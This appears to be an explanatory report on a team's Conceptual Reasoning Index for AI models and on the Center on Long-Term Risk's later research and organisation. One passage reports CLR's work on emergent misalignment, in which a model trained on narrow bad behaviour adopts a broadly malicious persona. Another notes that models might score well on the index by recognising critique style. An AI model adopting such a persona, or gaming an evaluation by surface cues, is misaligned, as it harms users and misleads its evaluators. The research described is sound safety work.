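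A draft from September 2025 describes 951 rated critiques. By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts. By then the team, working with Joe Benton and Ethan Perez of Anthropic, had also combined it with two other tests in the Conceptual Reasoning Index. One of the other tests checks whether a model's opinions are consistent. For example, a model contradicts itself if it gives a 30% chance that an AI system is conscious but a 40% chance that the system is conscious and deserves legal rights.

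Rating arguments makes up 60% of the index, and consistency and DTBench make up 20% each. Because human raters disagree somewhat, the team estimates that even an ideal judge would score about 85 on the arguments. The highest realistic total is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). Claude Opus 5 came first with 73.6. Decision theory is now a minor part of the team's best-known product, and it is the part where the top models have the least room to improve.

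The ratings depend heavily on Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments. But the raters agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them, including on about 50 arguments that four to six people rated independently. A more serious weakness is that critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while the long ones written by the team are almost always strong, so a model might score well by recognizing the style. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, by members of the project, describes training a model on the ratings and then testing it on reworded critiques. The model still did better than before training, so it had learned more than style.

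Other researchers have begun to use the dataset for purposes unrelated to Newcomb's problem. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses 747 critiques from it to test models given a different kind of training.

### CLR after 2025

CLR also moved toward experiments on language models. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor research director, but Taylor left in August, and Niels Warncke now leads the experimental work. In its *2025 Plans*, CLR said it wanted closer ties with leading AI companies and research that outsiders could easily understand. It considered helping AI assistants do research that can't rely on experiments, much as Oesterheld's team was doing, but chose to study model personas instead.

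CLR's researchers contributed to the discovery of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior picks up a malicious persona, a broad pattern of behavior that extends beyond what it was trained on. They also led work on inoculation prompting, a simple way to prevent this. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on this work, which has received a wider response than CLR's papers on program games.

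CLR's other main subject is safe Pareto improvements. Its staff began drafting policies that would make advanced AI systems more likely to use them, and planned to turn these policies into specific requests to AI companies in 2026. They are also studying when such efforts could backfire. CLR sought $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire up to three experimental researchers and someone to coordinate the acausal safety community.

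### What a university lab could not offer

Redwood gave the team a shared workplace and closer contact with the companies that train models. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* describes the nonprofit as an adviser to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. This contact matters for a team that wants to change how models reason, because companies don't have to act on a journal article. But the team already had contact with AI companies while at the university. Perez was a coauthor of the September 2025 draft, when Oesterheld and Cooper were apparently still at Carnegie Mellon.

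A nonprofit can also employ people whose experience would count for little in an academic career. Nguyen had less technical research experience than the other two, but had run fellowships and managed projects. The team could keep some of its work private too, whereas a doctoral student who did so would have little to show a thesis committee. The team did not plan to publicize its more esoteric aims widely, and it offered its full case for urgency only on request.

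This privacy makes the work harder to check. The dataset of arguments determines most of the index but is available only on request. Anthropic's staff helped build the index, and an Anthropic model ranked first on it. That is not evidence of bias, but outsiders could more easily trust the result if they could inspect the ratings. When the same researchers were at Carnegie Mellon, they regularly had to satisfy conference referees who had no stake in acausal safety.

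Leaving the university also makes it harder to train successors. Oesterheld still mentors young researchers through MATS, with one to two hours of individual meetings a week, according to MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*. This may be a good introduction to the subject, but it does not lead to a doctorate or to a post where they could supervise their own students. For now, Conitzer's lab still provides that route. He and his students Tewolde and Berker helped write the August 2026 paper on similar agents.
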